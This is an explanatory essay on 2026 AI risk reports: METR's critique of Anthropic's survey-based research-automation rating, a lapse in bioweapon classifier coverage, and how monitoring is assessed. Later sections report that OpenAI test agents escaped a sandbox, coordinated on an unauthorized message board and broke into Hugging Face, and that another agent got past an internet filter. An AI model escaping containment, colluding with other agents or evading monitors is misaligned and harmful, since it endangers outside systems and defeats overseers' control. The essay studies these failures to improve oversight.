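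METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show the model's limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it met the threshold.

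The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 49 percent. Even if every respondent chose it, they could all have thought the odds were nearly even, which is not a very low chance. METR recommended adding an option below 1 percent or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly said that the chance was below half, so Anthropic should have counted 15 low answers and one missing answer. METR had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up selectively with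 people whose answers implied more risk. If it had questioned the other 11 as closely, some might have raised their answers.

METR made several smaller criticisms of the survey. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The same kind of error would have made Anthropic's survey too cautious. But the employees also had to guess how much better a new model would perform with improved software, and METR was especially skeptical of guesses about models that people had hardly used.

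Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic didn't show that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons biology. METR thinks that order is likely but wanted to see the argument for it. Second, METR pointed out that AI could accelerate AI progress enormously without full automation, since it might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the overall direction. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low.

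Anthropic gave METR information that the public didn't have, including the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report, and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. From an earlier review of the sabotage report, METR also had five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. In return, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. It neither did so nor redacted anything, and METR was always free to say that a review was under way, so people could have noticed a veto. In future, METR wants Anthropic to be able to redact material but not veto publication.

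METR expected Anthropic to respond with two corrections, one about the missing answer and one restoring the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated version that assumes these corrections, and recommends reading the original. The updated version drops one significant objection and one minor one, but its verdict is the same.

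The reviews appeared on May 8, about ten weeks after the report they assessed. By then, Anthropic had published a risk assessment of Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that METR's review explicitly doesn't cover. A developer that wants outside review to influence a release would have to give reviewers its evidence beforehand and leave enough time to act on their findings.

Reviewers can also build their own case instead of assessing the developer's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR did this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might start operating outside the companies' control. The assessment window closed on March 16, so even this broader review couldn't cover the incidents that summer.

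### Why an unsupported conclusion can be true

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. This is consistent with its criticism, because a rating can be true even if the evidence given for it doesn't support it. Evidence fails to support a rating if we could easily have seen the same evidence with the rating false. Sixteen employees might choose "below 50 percent" whether the true chance was 1 percent or 40 percent, so their answers do little to distinguish the two.

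METR agreed because of other evidence. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible report that the model had automated one of them. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had similarly accepted the "very low" rating for sabotage while calling several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident.

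Months of public use provide good evidence about a model already on sale, but that evidence isn't available at release. It is also least useful for the harms these frameworks are meant to prevent, because the first clear sign of such a harm could be the catastrophe itself. METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic could have justified the same rating in February.

The distinction also matters for Google's test, because Google asks whether "the evidence suggests" that its safeguards are adequate. A company with harmless models but poor evidence would fail that test, as it should. If it passed because its conclusion happened to be true, it would have little reason to improve a method that might lead it to the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

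Anthropic had somewhat better evidence by August. thezvi describes CoBench, a test of how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic had already solved internally. Mythos 5 found the cause 50.3 percent of the time, and the unreleased Model 2 found it 62.8 percent of the time. Anthropic thinks a model that could completely replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. That figure is also a judgement, and the test doesn't address partial automation, but readers can compare the next model's score with the 85 percent estimate. Anthropic rated the risk "low" this time, with less confidence than before.

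### Conditions that void a justification

A score of 85 percent could work as a condition that voids the argument. If a model reached it, Anthropic could no longer say that its models were far from replacing its researchers. OpenAI has committed to writing down such conditions whenever it accepts a risk. For the model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, a useful set might be:

- a universal jailbreak for biology stays public and unrepaired for more than 30 days;
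- staff discover any route to the model that bypasses the classifiers;
- a new tool raises the model's score on practical laboratory tests by more than the safety margin allowed for;
- the number of people caught trying to misuse the model is double what the estimate assumed.

Each condition corresponds to a premise of the original decision and would be clear to someone who wasn't involved in it. The company would also need to name the person who watches for each condition and say what happens if it occurs, such as restricting access within a day. Otherwise staff could notice that a premise had failed and still spend weeks arguing about whether the conclusion still held.

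Under a looser condition in Anthropic's February report, the company would need to make its Risk Reports more comprehensive if it became less confident "for any reason" that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR agreed, and the condition is sensible but limited. It depends on Anthropic's confidence, which outsiders can't observe, and it leads to a fuller report rather than a change in how anyone uses the model.

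Laws that require incident reports can help, but much depends on what counts as an incident. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal defined a critical safety incident to cover the theft or malicious modification of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes injury or death. It also covered cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic had recently discovered a safeguard that had stopped working unnoticed, but a failure like that would probably not count unless one of these events followed.

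### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic pays outside vendors to supply people who converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not screen any of the traffic through its platforms for this work. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. The vendors vetted these people, and many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models.

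The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so the logs that should have revealed the problem were never created.

Anthropic's February Risk Report listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections against known types of weapon. While the company was writing the report, tens of thousands of people it hadn't vetted were in effect exempt. The report did not address the vendor platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic revised its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low".

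Anthropic also searched the transcripts for misuse. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 of them as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take many exchanges over weeks.

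This is probably right, since few of 50,000 people hired to rate answers would have wanted a biological weapon. But Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got in by taking a red-teaming job, and staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Even if all 30 were harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 could have been concerning, at 95 percent confidence.

Short conversations are also only partly reassuring. The figures average more than 2,600 exchanges per person, enough for someone to spread a project over many chats. A search that judged each transcript separately could miss such a project. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because some campaigns become visible only when a company looks across many requests.

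The gap affects the whole method of estimating risk, because red-teaming measures only how well a safeguard works on the traffic that passes through it. Suppose the classifiers stop 99 percent of the attackers who face them, but 2 percent of all attackers find a route without classifiers. About 3 percent then get help, three times the share that the red team's result implies. thezvi suspects that if someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance they had used such a route. Anthropic writes that it now thinks other unknown problems of this kind are more likely. Its August report describes one in another area, where filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

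An outside review of the February report would probably not have found the gap. METR didn't review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and the people who wrote them didn't know about the gap, so they couldn't have told a reviewer. A test might have caught it in the first week. Staff could regularly send a known harmful request through every route to the model, including vendors' routes, and check that the classifiers block it and the log records the attempt.

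Anthropic discovered another problem on the same platforms only because of an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but access had been possible for several weeks. A company that reports only its response time leaves out the longer and more dangerous part of the exposure.

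### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking ability in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. In a separate investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone.

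This removed a premise from more than one kind of safety argument. Developers often test models with some safeguards off, which is reasonable only if the model can't reach anyone outside. If the sandbox can fail, a test of dangerous abilities is itself a deployment that could cause harm, so it needs monitoring and a way to stop the agents.

OpenAI could have learned of the problem earlier. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar cites OpenAI's own report that an internal team saw the models' unauthorized communication in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but that its significance was not escalated. Casar also asks whether anyone at Anthropic, or at the security company Irregular, saw unusual activity in Anthropic's test environments before Anthropic began searching its records on July 23. He says Anthropic's first reply did not address the question.

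### What the replay shows

OpenAI has since built new monitoring and replayed the July incident through it. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test was useful because a failure would have been strong evidence against the monitoring. The result shows that the system can recognize at least one real escape and would have given staff more than a day to shut the agents down.

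This result is much weaker evidence about other escapes. The people who built the monitoring knew what had happened in July and almost certainly designed for it. thezvi makes the same objection to Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe. A developer's success against dangers it has prepared for is little evidence that it can handle unexpected ones, unless the dangers on the list are like a "held-out test set", meaning examples kept from the designers until the test. Even if the July incident had been new to the monitoring, it would be a single trial, and by the formula behind the rule of three, the system could still miss up to 95 percent of escapes.

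The replay also leaves out false alarms, which can make staff miss a real alert, as they can when a company monitors its users. Anthropic's monitoring has a second stage that reduces false positives by a factor of about 185, but according to thezvi it also discards most of the true positives in two kinds of case. Staff also have to act on the alerts they see. The warning in late May reached people who had six weeks to act, so earlier detection alone would not have been enough.

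The 30-hour margin also depends on how slowly the July agents worked. If staff need two hours to respond to an alert, they would stop a newer model that took three hours from escape to breach with about half an hour to spare, but they would be too late to stop one that took two hours, even if the alert came just as quickly. The July agents couldn't adapt to monitoring that didn't yet exist, whereas later models may learn what it detects.

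OpenAI had an unplanned test in September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI reports that the incident was flagged within 15 minutes. It stopped the run and soon afterwards paused other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

This is better evidence than the replay, because the escape was new and the staff had to respond while it was happening. It also shows a company changing course when a premise fails, which did not happen after the late May warning. But the agent's escape confirms that OpenAI can't depend on containment. A query to a chatbot is also very different from a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents, and 15 minutes might be too slow to stop a harm that takes five minutes.

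The known incidents are also a selected sample. We know about the September escape because someone flagged it, while an escape that the monitoring missed would enter the record only if somebody else noticed it, as Hugging Face did in July. A list of detected incidents can therefore show a perfect detection rate however many escapes the system misses. Even if September is added to July as a second success, two successes in two fair trials are compatible with missing up to 78 percent of escapes.

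Blind tests would be more informative here too. A separate team could stage escapes, varying the methods and speed, and report how many the monitoring staff caught and how quickly. Companies could also exchange incident records, so that OpenAI could test its system on Anthropic's three break-ins and Anthropic could test its own on the Hugging Face attack. The test would be fair only if the designers finalized their system before seeing the records.

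Anthropic has tried something close to this. In February and March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking its internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi at first found this comforting, then realized it meant Anthropic had already found the worst known weaknesses and not yet removed them. The public version of the August report withholds the details to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred where the monitoring sampled only 0.2 percent of the traffic.
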